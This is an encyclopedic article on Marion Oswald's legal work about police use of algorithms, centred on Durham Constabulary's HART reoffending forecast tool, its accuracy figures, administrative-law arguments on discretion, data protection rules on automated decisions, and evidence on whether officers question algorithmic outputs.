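# Marion Oswald on human judgment and oversight of police algorithms

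## Oswald's work and the Durham risk assessment tool

Marion Oswald is a British legal scholar who studies how police forces and other public bodies use algorithms. Since 2017 Oswald has argued that police officers may use an algorithm's output as advice but must make the decision themselves. Much of that argument came from work on one program, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used to forecast whether people under arrest would reoffend.

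Three terms recur in this work. An algorithm-assisted decision is one in which a human must approve or apply an algorithm's output. Discretion is an official's legal power to choose between lawful options on the merits of the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. This concerns lawyers because an officer can legally have discretion and still accept the output without using that discretion.

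### Career and main writings

Oswald is Professor of Law at Northumbria University and a Senior Visiting Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. According to Northumbria University's page *Professor Marion Oswald*, Oswald worked as a lawyer in government and in technology companies before specialising in how police and national security bodies use data. Oswald chairs the data ethics committee of West Midlands Police and its Police and Crime Commissioner, sits on the Home Office-sponsored Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, and advised a House of Lords committee on its 2021–22 inquiry into new technologies and the law. Since 2024 Oswald has led a four-year, £3.4 million project on probabilistic AI, meaning systems that output estimates of likelihood. Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures* describes the project's work as mapping the AI tools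 used across criminal justice, writing guidance on their scientific and legal validity, and staging mock trials with AI outputs as evidence. The project draws on expertise from police forces, the Home Office, the legal charity JUSTICE and Microsoft, so Oswald works with many of the institutions under study.

The main writings, by date:

- 2016: a study of police intelligence and algorithmic analysis, with Jamie Grace, which drew on freedom of information requests.
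- 2018: Oswald, Grace and colleagues, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, the paper on HART, first posted online in September 2017.
- 2018: *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, as sole author.
- 2018: a report on machine learning and police decisions for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, with Alexander Babuta and Christine Rinik.
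- 2019 and 2020: two more RUSI reports with Babuta, on algorithmic bias and on data analytics in the police forces of England and Wales.
- 2026: *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, a workshop report on large language models, with Nneoma Ogbonna, Mackenzie Jorgensen and Muffy Calder.

### What HART forecast, and for whom

After an arrest in England and Wales, a custody officer decides what happens to the suspect. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, lists the options: take no further action, grant bail with or without conditions, hold the suspect in custody, prosecute, or use an out-of-court disposal, which deals with the offence without a prosecution. The officer weighs the evidence and the public interest. A national scoring guide, the gravity matrix, helps the officer judge how serious the present offence is, but it does not estimate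 what the suspect may do next. Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge built HART with the Durham force to estimate that.

HART placed each suspect in one of three groups according to what it forecast for the following two years. High risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence. Moderate risk meant a new offence but no serious one, and low risk meant no new offence.

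The moderate group mattered most in practice because suspects in it could enter Checkpoint, an out-of-court programme then on trial in Durham that aimed to reduce reoffending. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, reports that suspects who completed Checkpoint avoided charge and prosecution, and that a high-risk forecast made a suspect ineligible. The reasoning seems to follow from the definitions of the risk groups. A programme against reoffending has little to offer someone who will not reoffend anyway, while diverting someone who is about to commit a serious offence endangers the public. The moderate group consists of people who will probably offend again without doing grave harm. The forecast could therefore affect whether a suspect near the boundary between moderate and high risk was prosecuted.

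### From 509 trees to one forecast

HART used a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of questions about a case, for example whether the suspect's first offence came before a certain age. Each answer leads to another question, until the tree reaches a forecast of high, moderate or low risk. The software built each of HART's 509 trees from random selections of past cases and predictors, so the trees made different mistakes. For a new suspect, each tree produced one forecast, and HART used the most common one.

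HART was built using records of about 104,000 custody events in Durham between 2008 and 2012, including what followed each one. It used 34 predictors, most of which described the suspect's offending history. In written evidence to Parliament in April 2017, Oswald and Urwin listed age, gender, home postcode and the number of police intelligence reports among the others. HART counted those reports without regard to their content or reliability. In Urwin's data, suspects in the low-risk group had an average of under two reports, while those in the high-risk group had about 71.

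The model's trees contained over 4.2 million decision points in total, each depending on the ones before it. Oswald and colleagues wrote that the force could publish these details, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time. An officer could not realistically trace why the model rated a given suspect as high risk.

The three-way label also did not show how close a vote had been. Urwin examined nine cases from 2013 to see what correct and incorrect forecasts looked like. One suspect received 198 votes for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, and so was rated low risk by two votes. The police later arrested this person for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm, and a court found the suspect not guilty. Another suspect was rated high risk by 248 votes to 242 for moderate, and was not arrested again in the two years.

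### Why the tool overestimated risk

The builders of a random forest can treat some mistakes as more serious than others. Urwin used "dangerous" for errors in which HART put a suspect in too low a risk group and "cautious" for those in which it put one in too high a group. The worst error for Durham was a low-risk forecast for somebody who went on to commit a serious offence. The force therefore had the model weighted against that error and accepted that it would make more cautious errors as a result.

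Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, point out that a weighting of this kind is a value judgment. It treats mistakenly restricting a harmless person as less bad than mistakenly releasing a dangerous one. Many people would agree with that ranking, but a cautious error harms an identifiable suspect, who may lose the chance to join Checkpoint. An officer who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell that the tool was designed to err toward higher ratings.

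### What the validation measured

Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice, tested the model for a master's thesis at Cambridge. The test used 14,882 custody events from 2013, a year that had played no part in building HART. Urwin ran each event through the model and compared the forecast with the police record of the next 24 months. The results, as shares of all events, were these:

| HART forecast | Serious offence followed | Lesser offence followed | No offence followed | All |
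|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.26% | 10.01% | 2.23% | 18.49% |
| Moderate | 4.88% | 32.53% | 13.55% | 50.95% |
| Low | 0.73% | 5.81% | 24.02% | 30.55% |
| All | 11.86% | 48.35% | 39.79% | 100% |

Forecast and outcome matched in 62.8% of events (the diagonal of the table). This overall accuracy was lower than the 68.5% estimated when the model was built, by testing each tree on cases held back while growing it. Some drop is normal when a model is used on new data. Forecasting moderate risk for every suspect would have been right 48.4% of the time in 2013.

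The fall was much steeper for the cases that mattered most to the tool's purpose, those followed by a serious offence. HART had forecast high risk in 72.6% of these cases at construction, but in only 52.7% in 2013. Most of the rest were forecast as moderate risk, the group eligible for Checkpoint. By the table's figures, a serious offence followed nearly one in ten moderate forecasts in 2013, compared with fewer than one in twenty at construction.

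Of HART's high-risk forecasts for 2013, 33.8% proved correct, down from 48.5%. About two thirds of the suspects it labelled high risk therefore did not go on to commit a recorded serious offence, though most of them did commit a lesser one. A custody officer looking at a high-risk forecast would need the 33.8% figure, which is much lower than 62.8%.

Urwin gave more weight to the worst error, a low-risk forecast followed by a serious offence. Only 2.4% of low-risk forecasts were followed by one, and Urwin concluded that Durham could be 98% sure of avoiding that outcome if officers followed the tool. That figure is correct for low-risk forecasts, but serious offences were rare anyway. No serious offence followed 88% of all events in the sample, so HART improved on the base rate by about ten percentage points. HART issued more high-risk forecasts in a more violent year because the people passing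 through custody had different records. Urwin suggested that the model had become more cautious in response to the violence, but a finished random forest does not adjust itself.

In all these figures, "offence" means an arrest in Durham. The arson case still counts as a serious outcome even though a court found the suspect not guilty, and so do two others of Urwin's nine cases in which the police took no further action. An offence in a neighbouring county would not count. HART also did not use the Police National Computer, which holds criminal records from across the country. In five of the nine cases, that database held warning markers, for violence or mental health for example, that were not available to the model.

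### Who stood behind the figures

The 2018 paper brought these numbers to a wider public. Its authors were Oswald, then at the University of Winchester; Jamie Grace of Sheffield Hallam University; Sheena Urwin of Durham Constabulary, which used the tool; and Geoffrey Barnes of Cambridge, who had built it. Barnes had also supervised Urwin's thesis and written the code that produced the validation data. Oswald and colleagues call the validation "independent", which fairly describes the data, since the model had not been trained on it, but not the people who ran the test.

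Kent and colleagues advise police forces not to rely on validation by a tool's own developers, and note that HART's source code is, as far as they know, not public. An outsider could not have repeated Urwin's test. Still, the authors published unflattering figures about their own tool, which counts somewhat in their favour. Their tie to the tool matters less for the paper's legal proposals, which any lawyer can check against the case law. All four authors, including the police official, made these proposals, which include ALGO-CARE, an eight-part checklist for police algorithms, and "experimental proportionality", a way of permitting unproven tools under control and for a limited time.

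### Postcodes and profiles

Critics focused on where HART's information about suspects came from. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* objected that a postcode can stand in for social and demographic characteristics and so reinforce existing bias. The HART paper had conceded much of this. In a passage quoted by Fair Trials, it describes a possible feedback loop in which police respond to forecasts by concentrating on high-risk postcodes, make more arrests there, and feed those arrests into the next version of the model, which then rates the same postcodes even higher. Fair Trials gives no measurement of such a loop in Durham, and the loop could occur only if the force rebuilt the model on newer arrests. The mechanism is still plausible because HART was trained on arrests.

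Durham had also bought neighbourhood profiles from Experian, a credit-reference company. Fair Trials found that the profile categories included "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope", the second of which listed Abdi and Asha as typical first names. In *Considering the 'FAT' implications of the use of machine learning*, a set of slides from around the start of 2020, Oswald listed the Experian code as "in the process of being removed", while the ordinary postcode stayed on the list of predictors.

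Removing one variable may not achieve much. Kent and colleagues warn that a complex model can learn racial patterns from the remaining variables. Testing for this in Durham would have been hard because 97% of the people arrested there were white. Everyone else accounted for fewer than 500 events a year, too few to judge accuracy well for any single minority group.

### How many people, and when it ended

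Fair Trials found through a freedom of information request that Durham had used the tool to assess 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021. The breakdown of 12,262 moderate, 7,111 low and 3,292 high assessments adds up to 400 more than the stated total, and Fair Trials does not explain the gap. It infers that the people in the high group were probably charged and not offered rehabilitation, but Durham has not released the number of people it charged or diverted after an assessment. In late 2016, the force was still hiding the forecasts from custody officers for research purposes, so some of these assessments cannot have influenced anybody's decision.

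Fair Trials also compared HART to flipping a coin, citing an accuracy of 53.8%. That figure comes from a later study by Barnes of people in custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson (2022) reported it in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, along with a slightly lower score for the officers themselves. The coin is the wrong comparison because HART chose among three groups, so a random pick would be right about a third of the time. The decline in accuracy is more worrying than the 53.8% itself. Accuracy was 68.5% on the data used to build the model, 62.8% a year later and 53.8% some four years later. The samples differ, so the model's age may not explain all of the decline, but one would expect a model built on data ending in 2012 to become less accurate.

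The sources disagree on when Durham stopped using HART. Thompson, writing for a police trade publication, says it was in September 2020, after the research project had finished. Fair Trials says 2021, as do Kent and colleagues, who cite Fair Trials. September 2020 is more precise and probably the better date, although the disclosed figures run into 2021. No source disputes the reason the force gave, which was the resources needed "to constantly refine and refresh the model" to satisfy ethical and legal oversight. Urwin had advised the force in a 2016 thesis to consider how often it would have to rebuild HART and what that would cost.

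## What it means for an algorithm to be advisory

ALGO-CARE, the checklist that came out of the Durham work, begins with the item "Advisory". Under this item, a police force considers whether officers use the algorithm's assessment as advice, whether a human officer keeps the discretion to decide, and what other human decisions will make the outcome more objective. The other seven items are Lawful, Granularity (whether the output is detailed enough for its purpose), Ownership, Challengeable, Accuracy, Responsible and Explainable.

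A force could answer the first two questions by pointing to its own rules, which say that the officer decides. In their April 2017 evidence to Parliament, Oswald and Urwin set a harder standard, saying that the custody officer should be able to override the tool "both in theory and in practice" where other factors suggest a different outcome. In their notes to the checklist, they tell forces to consider whether a supposedly advisory assessment has undue influence in practice. They also wanted officers to document the factors behind each override, which helps later reviewers. But if officers have to explain only their disagreements with the tool, agreeing with it becomes easier.

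The checklist's notes allow an algorithm to determine an outcome, but the force must justify this under the other seven items, and data protection rights may then apply. Oswald's own paper of the following year gives the legal case for keeping the officer in charge.

### The argument from administrative law

Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, starts from English administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

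1. Parliament gives certain decisions to a particular official or body, which must consider the merits of each case.
2. An algorithm lacks some of the relevant facts, and its output covers a narrower question than the one the official has to decide.
3. An official who follows the output unthinkingly has therefore not made the decision that Parliament assigned, and has acted unlawfully.

The first premise is long established in law. In British Oxygen (1971), a company applied for government grants towards gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that an authority may have a general policy as long as it does not refuse to listen at all. An authority that does refuse to listen has fettered its discretion, which means it has unlawfully given up its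 choice by following a rule without considering the case.

Oswald cites Walsh (1992) for a different failing, in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. This is a form of improper delegation, because the official signs a decision that the adviser has in effect made.

Oswald argues that staff who rely unthinkingly on a tool their own organisation built may be fettering the organisation's discretion, and that staff who do the same with an outside company's tool may be delegating the decision illegally. She calls the underlying loss of judgment "judgmental atrophy", a term she takes from the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt.

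The idea of fettering discretion fits software better than the idea of delegating it. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, McCann (2023) argues that an algorithm has no discretion of its own, and that the danger is that it reduces the discretion of the people around it. In Durham, people made the real choices when they decided how much worse a dangerous error was than a cautious one. Oswald similarly worries that decision-making may move to the earlier, technical stages of a system's design, and on both accounts the custody officer is not the one who chooses.

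The cases require less of an officer than ALGO-CARE does. The company lost in British Oxygen, so a force could probably adopt a policy of normally following a tool if its officers listened to reasons for an exception. An officer who agrees with the tool in 95 decisions out of 100 may have acted lawfully in all of them, since the legal test is whether the officer considered each one.

None of the cases above involved an algorithm. According to Local Government Lawyer's summary, a Law Commission report found that fundamental questions remain unanswered, including whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function. The report also found that judicial review, the court procedure for challenging public decisions, is poorly suited to examining such systems. Oswald's conclusion is a reasonable extension of existing law, but the courts could still set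 the boundary elsewhere.

### Tests for relevance and discretion

Officials must also take account of relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. In Venables (1998), the Home Secretary had set a minimum term for two boys convicted of murder, and the court held it wrong to have taken newspaper campaigns and public demands into account. Statisticians use "relevant" differently, to mean that a factor improves the forecast. The criminologist Richard Berk has written that shoe size could go into a model if it predicted reoffending, whatever the reason. A lawyer would object to that, and Oswald proposes that a human deciding whether an output is relevant should consider four things:

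- whether the inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the tool performs in live use
- how much the factors outside the algorithm matter to the decision
- how uncertain it is that the inputs cause the predicted outcome.

HART's count of intelligence reports shows why the last of these matters. Suspects with many reports reoffended more seriously, but a report does not cause an offence, and a high count may partly reflect how closely the police were already watching someone.

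A custody officer could hardly run this test alone during a shift. Oswald describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in which people chose between two programs that classified documents as being about Christianity or atheism. When they judged by accuracy on test data, they tended to pick the worse program, which relied on meaningless words such as "Posting". Once they saw explanations of individual predictions, they could spot the fault. But those users knew what a text about Christianity should contain. Oswald concedes that non-experts may struggle to understand what drives a risk score, and that asking them to judge its relevance could set them up to fail. The force's managers therefore have to do much of the work, and Oswald says they need fuller information on accuracy than front-line officers do.

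The legal duty to consider relevant information could also lead officials to use algorithms. In 2018 the High Court held that the Parole Board should have sought more information about the offending of John Worboys, a convicted rapist. Oswald suggests that courts may one day expect such information to include an algorithmic risk assessment. An officer would then have to consider the output but could still reject it.

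Under Oswald's test for discretion, a human must remain able to assess relevant factors that nobody anticipated and to judge whether the algorithm was designed for the decision at hand. A public body should not insert an algorithm where it would prevent the exercise of discretion, either because the algorithm cannot include every relevant factor or because parts of the decision cannot properly be coded. No tool includes every relevant factor, so the test would rule out almost every tool if incompleteness were enough. An incomplete tool fails only if it prevents discretion, so it passes if the officer can supply what is missing and act on it.

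### A high-risk forecast and the bail decision

Oswald uses section 38 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 to show how a forecast can differ from a legal question. Under that section, once the police have charged a suspect, the custody officer must release the suspect, with or without bail, unless an exception applies. One exception is that the officer has reasonable grounds for believing detention is necessary to prevent the suspect from committing an offence. Others concern injury to another person, damage to property, and interference with justice.

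Durham built HART for its Checkpoint programme, not for bail, but suppose an officer has a high-risk forecast for a man charged with burglary and must decide whether to detain him. In Urwin's 2013 data, about 88% of high-risk forecasts were followed by a new arrest within two years, counting serious and lesser offences together. This is a weaker reason to detain him than it looks, because detention under section 38 lasts only until the first court hearing, usually a day or two away. If the risk were the same every day, an 88% chance over two years would come to about 0.3% a day. The risk in the first days could be higher if people tend to reoffend soon after release, but a two-year forecast cannot show whether they do.

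Detention must also be necessary. The officer has to consider whether a milder measure would work, such as a curfew or a ban on going near an address, and HART did not forecast how a suspect would behave under such conditions. The officer may know that the suspect has a job and a family expecting him home, which favours release. Or the suspect may have threatened a witness on the way to the station, which could justify detention even if HART forecast a low risk.

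An officer who detains a man only because the tool rates him "high risk" has substituted the forecast for the legal test. An officer who treats the forecast as one reason among several, considers a curfew, and still finds detention necessary has used the tool as advice, even though the man is detained in both cases.

### Why not simply use the more accurate prediction?

The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl argued in 1996 that using the less accurate of two prediction methods is irrational and even unethical. In their example, an equation predicts that an applicant, Jones, will do well at dental school, while the dean's committee, using the same facts, predicts that Jones will do poorly. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones, so it has to follow one method, and it should follow the one with the better record. Oswald finds this point hard to dispute.

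The argument has support among senior judges. Lord Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, listed accuracy among the advantages of algorithms and cited research in which HART was more accurate than experienced officers. But the gap in accuracy in the later Durham study was small.

Oswald accepts that statistical methods do better than people when both have the same data, but replies that their data often differ. HART used only Durham's own records, while a custody officer may know about a suspect's mental health, family or employment, the victim's circumstances, or a link to organised crime that never led to an arrest. This reply succeeds only in part, because extra knowledge improves a judgment only if the officer weighs it well, and Oswald offers no test of whether custody officers do.

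It would be difficult to test whether the officer or the algorithm forecasts more accurately. Oswald and Urwin describe cases where one rates a suspect high risk and the other rates the same suspect low. If the force always acts on the higher rating and the suspect goes to prison, nobody can find out which forecast was right.

Grove and Meehl proposed dealing with missing facts by adding them to the model. This was partly feasible for HART. Oswald and colleagues wrote that the tool would stay limited to Durham's data "for the time being", so the gap was not a permanent feature of algorithms, and any argument based on missing databases weakens as forces connect more of them.

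Oswald gives two reasons why more data would not close the gap completely. The first is that turning family ties or the effects of an illness into data can oversimplify them. This is true, but a busy officer's notes on a family also leave out a good deal. The second is that someone will always have a relevant circumstance that the model wasn't trained on. This applies to any model, however large, but it justifies departing from the forecast only in unusual cases. A force could tell its officers to follow the forecast unless they can name a fact that the model lacked, which would probably be lawful under British Oxygen.

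Oswald's best reply is that a correct forecast does not settle what to do. Suppose the equation predicts that Jones will do poorly, the university admits Jones under a policy of taking students from deprived backgrounds, and Jones does poorly. The admission may still have been right. Similarly, an officer's decision to release a suspect who has strong family ties and a plan to deal with a drug problem may be reasonable even if the suspect then reoffends. Oswald cites the principles of the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, under which a decision should be judged by whether it was reasonable in the circumstances at the time.

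This reply to Grove and Meehl succeeds because better prediction cannot determine how much risk justifies locking someone up. But it doesn't give officers a reason to replace the forecast with a hunch. An officer who accepts a high-risk forecast but thinks a curfew is enough has made the judgment that section 38 requires. If an officer simply feels that the suspect will behave, they should be able to point to something the model did not include.

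### Automated decisions in data protection law

Separate rules cover decisions that a computer makes alone. For police forces, these are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Parliament rewrote them through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new sections, 50A to 50D, have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The new rules are more permissive than those they replaced. Under the former section 49, in Part 3 (*Law enforcement processing*), a force could not take a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. That ban now covers only decisions that rely on "sensitive processing", which includes processing data on race or health, and it has a further exception for explicit consent. A force may leave other significant decisions, meaning those with an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious one, to a computer if it tells the person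 about the decision and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but it does require considering how far the decision relies on profiling, and tools like HART do profile people. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore lower the standard without a new Act.

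The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has begun to specify what the test requires. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The review must happen in every case and before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The draft does not say how much time a reviewer needs, which matters a good deal in a busy custody suite.

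The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers general data protection law. It notes that the police have similar but separate provisions and refers them to other guidance. That guidance, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is under review and still describes the old rule, though it rejects a "token review" and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2026, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0*, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

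A tool can pass the data protection test without being advisory in Oswald's sense. An officer might read every file carefully and still follow the forecast each time because the force's policy allows no exceptions. The careful reading could count as meaningful involvement, but the policy would fetter the officer's discretion.

The test can work against suspects, because once a force shows meaningful human involvement, the safeguards in section 50C no longer apply and the suspect has to rely on other law to learn about the tool or contest the result. A force therefore has a reason to describe its officers' involvement as meaningful even when it is minimal. A force may also omit the safeguards where they would, for example, prejudice the investigation of crime, provided it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. It could then lawfully let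 a computer decide first and have a human look at the case only afterwards. ALGO-CARE's "Advisory" item would require a special justification for that arrangement.

### Decisions closed to algorithms

In the HART paper, Oswald and colleagues argue that some decisions affect society and individuals too deeply for an emerging technology to influence them at all, even as advice. Their examples are decisions that may affect the right to life, under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and those that affect the fundamentals of a fair trial. Their "experimental proportionality" would not extend to these decisions.

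The exclusion goes further than the argument about discretion. If officers could be relied on to treat an output only as advice, there would be less reason to withhold it in the most serious cases, where extra evidence might be most useful. The authors seem to doubt that a human decision-maker is enough protection when the tool is unproven and a mistake could lead to someone's death.

They did not say exactly where the boundary lies, and called for clarity about the categories. One hard case is Clare's Law, the scheme under which police can warn someone about a partner's violent past, named after a woman whose former boyfriend murdered her. A wrong decision there can affect the right to life. Yet Oswald thinks algorithms could help officers make "better bets" about when to disclose, and Oswald and Urwin name the scheme as a possible use. HART itself forecast serious offences, including murder.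 The authors must therefore have had a narrower category in mind than "may affect the right to life", because that category would have ruled out their own tool.

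## Whether officers really question the output

Oswald's writings point to three reasons why officers may not use their discretion: automation bias, judgmental atrophy, and pressure from managers or from the wording on a screen. Any of these can make the output decisive in practice, even though the force's rules call the tool advisory.

### Bias, atrophy and pressure

Automation bias can affect an officer on the first day with a tool. An officer who sees "high risk" on the screen may assume that the computer has considered more than a person could, and so read the file less closely. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of error that result. Sometimes people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer refuses a suspect a place on Checkpoint even though the file gives good reasons to offer one.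 Sometimes they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an officer overlooks a threat because HART forecast a low risk.

Judgmental atrophy develops over months or years. An officer who has relied on forecasts for that long gets little practice at weighing a suspect's history, and a recruit may never learn how. Such an officer might sense that a forecast is wrong but be unable to say why. Oswald quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who thought the problem starts when chess software goes "from coach to oracle".

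Pressure can sway even an officer who doubts the forecast and has the skill to challenge it. In 2018 Oswald predicted that if a public body gave staff the impression that they must follow an algorithm, somebody would sooner or later challenge its decisions in court. The same article warned that blunt labels such as "high" and "low" can push officers in one direction when the officers cannot see how the tool reached its result. The label also changes what an officer risks. If an officer releases a "high risk" suspect who then attacks someone, the forecast is on record, but if the officer detains a suspect who would have done no harm, nobody will ever find out.

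The remedies also differ, because a course on automation bias does not help an officer who fears blame, and a supportive manager cannot restore a skill that an officer has lost.

Oswald (2022), in *‘Give Me A Ping, Vasili. One Ping Only’*, argues that the success of machine learning depends on "empowered people". The article began as a keynote address in July 2021, and its title quotes a submarine captain's order in the film *The Hunt for Red October*. Oswald sees promise in data science for police risk assessment, but warns against assuming that the technology answers the question the police need to answer. An officer needs skill to notice such a mismatch and enough standing to act on it. Empowerment is therefore a good answer to pressure but a weaker one to automation bias, because an officer who never suspects a mismatch will not use the power to object.

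### What Durham's blind forecasts can show

Durham collected relevant data in the autumn of 2016. Custody officers answered two yes-or-no questions about each suspect, namely whether the police in Durham would arrest the person for a new offence within two years and whether any such offence would be serious. The two answers gave a forecast of high, moderate or low risk. HART made its own forecast for the same suspect, which the force hid from the officer. Urwin, who calls this "wilful blindness", obtained 888 pairs of forecasts between 20 September and 9 November. Officers completed about 80% of the forecasts required of them, and they may have skipped the busiest shifts or the hardest cases.

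Oswald and colleagues reported early results in which officers' forecasts matched HART's 55.5% of the time. Officers tended to avoid both extremes, so 61.4% of their forecasts were for moderate risk. The paper's summary doesn't specify whether officers had seen HART's forecast first, but the technology site Motherboard, which gave the agreement as 56%, reported that they were not shown it, so the two sets of forecasts were independent.

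Agreement between officers and HART is low. If HART's forecasts were split among the three groups in the same proportions as in 2013, an officer who answered "moderate" for every suspect would have matched them 51% of the time.

These figures cannot measure automation bias or show that Durham's officers resisted HART, because the officers had not seen its forecasts. The 44.5% disagreement is still useful as a baseline. A force could show officers HART's forecast after they had recorded their own, and count how many changed their minds. If agreement rose to 90%, the tool would clearly have a strong influence, though the force would still have to check whether the changes made the forecasts better or worse.

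Thompson reported that in Barnes's later study, HART was right 53.8% of the time and officers 52.2%. HART did clearly better with low-risk forecasts, getting 78.8% right against the officers' 66.5%. Thompson also reported that HART rated as high risk 89.8% of the people who came back for a serious offence, while officers did so for 81.2%. HART's 89.8% is hard to reconcile with its 52.7% on the same measure in 2013. The new figure may count everyone HART did not rate as low risk, which would have given 94% in 2013.

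The overall figures suggest that an officer who always deferred to HART would have gained very little accuracy. When the officer and HART agree, they are right or wrong together, so the whole gap in accuracy, 1.6 percentage points, comes from the cases where they disagree. If they disagreed in 44.5% of cases throughout the study, then in every hundred disagreements HART was right in only about four more cases than the officer. The argument for following HART was stronger when it forecast low risk.

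These results are preliminary, and they come from the tool's own builder. It is also unclear whether officers were still working without HART's forecasts in the study's last cases, in October 2017. While the study was still running, Motherboard reported that Durham planned to introduce HART within three months. If officers saw the forecasts in later cases, some of their accuracy may have come from HART.

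### Officers who kept their discretion

In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022), of the University of Hull, interviewed seven officers who could see the scores. The interviews took place in 2018 in an unnamed, mid-sized English force. The force used a different tool from HART, one that multiplied a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a score for the harm of their past offences, and ranked every suspect and convicted offender in the database. Officers used the ranking to decide whom to investigate, arrest or support first.

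The interviewees did question the scores. They filtered the list by area or type of offence, opened the case files behind a high score, and kept working on local problems that the ranking missed. A chief inspector described a woman who appeared on the "most wanted" list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry. She had not been charged, and officers took her off the list after reading the records. In another case, a high score led officers to look again at a quarrel between two brothers. They found that one brother had a worrying history and put stronger safeguards in place.

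The same chief inspector feared that after a tragedy someone would point to the score and ask, "Why didn't you do it?" In priority-setting meetings, officers had to justify their decisions against the scores, especially when they wanted to ignore one. Oswald warned of this pressure, and it existed in a force whose officers kept their discretion. An officer in that position can depart from a score, but doing so takes more explanation than following it.

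The study is weak evidence that officers in general resist automation bias. The force's business intelligence manager introduced Marciniak to the interviewees, who came from a list of "power users" who knew the software well and mostly liked it. Marciniak relied on their own accounts and did not observe the meetings. People who defer to a machine without noticing will not mention it in an interview. The study is better evidence about how to design these tools, because officers caught the error about the murder inquiry by opening the records behind the score. Officers using HART had no comparable way to check a forecast.

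Oswald's 2018 RUSI report with Babuta and Rinik called for research on how algorithms influence officers' behaviour, according to Police Professional's *Police machine learning may have ‘unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate’*. It also called for a clear process for cases where an officer and an algorithm disagree. Such a process could protect officers like the chief inspector, provided it did not treat every disagreement as the officer's mistake.

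### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments should stop relying on human oversight to prevent harm from algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including the UK's data protection law. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, fourteen require that a human keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

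Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in the United States, by contrast, relied too little on algorithms. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output led people to put more trust in wrong advice. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, managed to override many of an algorithm's errors.

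Oswald's account does not explain the behaviour of the American judges. Automation bias, atrophy and pressure all lead to too much deference, whereas these judges used their discretion freely but badly.

Green's second argument is that oversight policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency can buy a doubtful algorithm, reassure the public that a human makes the final decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also finds it contradictory that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. The contradiction was milder in Durham, where officers forecast almost as well as HART.

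None of this affects Oswald's legal argument. If Parliament gave a decision to the custody officer, the officer has to make it, whether or not officers are good at it. But Green's evidence weakens the assumption that an officer's final say protects the suspect. A force can truthfully tell an ALGO-CARE reviewer that its officers retain discretion, even if those officers would catch few bad forecasts.

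Oswald's 2018 article offers a reply. Under its test for discretion, a public body should not use an algorithm that prevents officials from exercising it. If officers nearly always defer to a tool, one can argue that it prevents discretion even if the rules let them overrule it, and that the force should withdraw it. Green's evidence would then be a reason to reject particular tools under Oswald's test. Green similarly argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only on condition that people override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

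Oswald could also reply that some of Green's studies count an override as a mistake when it makes a prediction less accurate, while an officer may have good reasons that are not predictions, such as the availability of a curfew. Experiments that Green cites weaken this reply. When judges, law students and laypeople made simulated decisions on bail or sentencing, those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. An officer may sincerely believe that the forecast was one factor among several, even when it led them to give the others much less weight.

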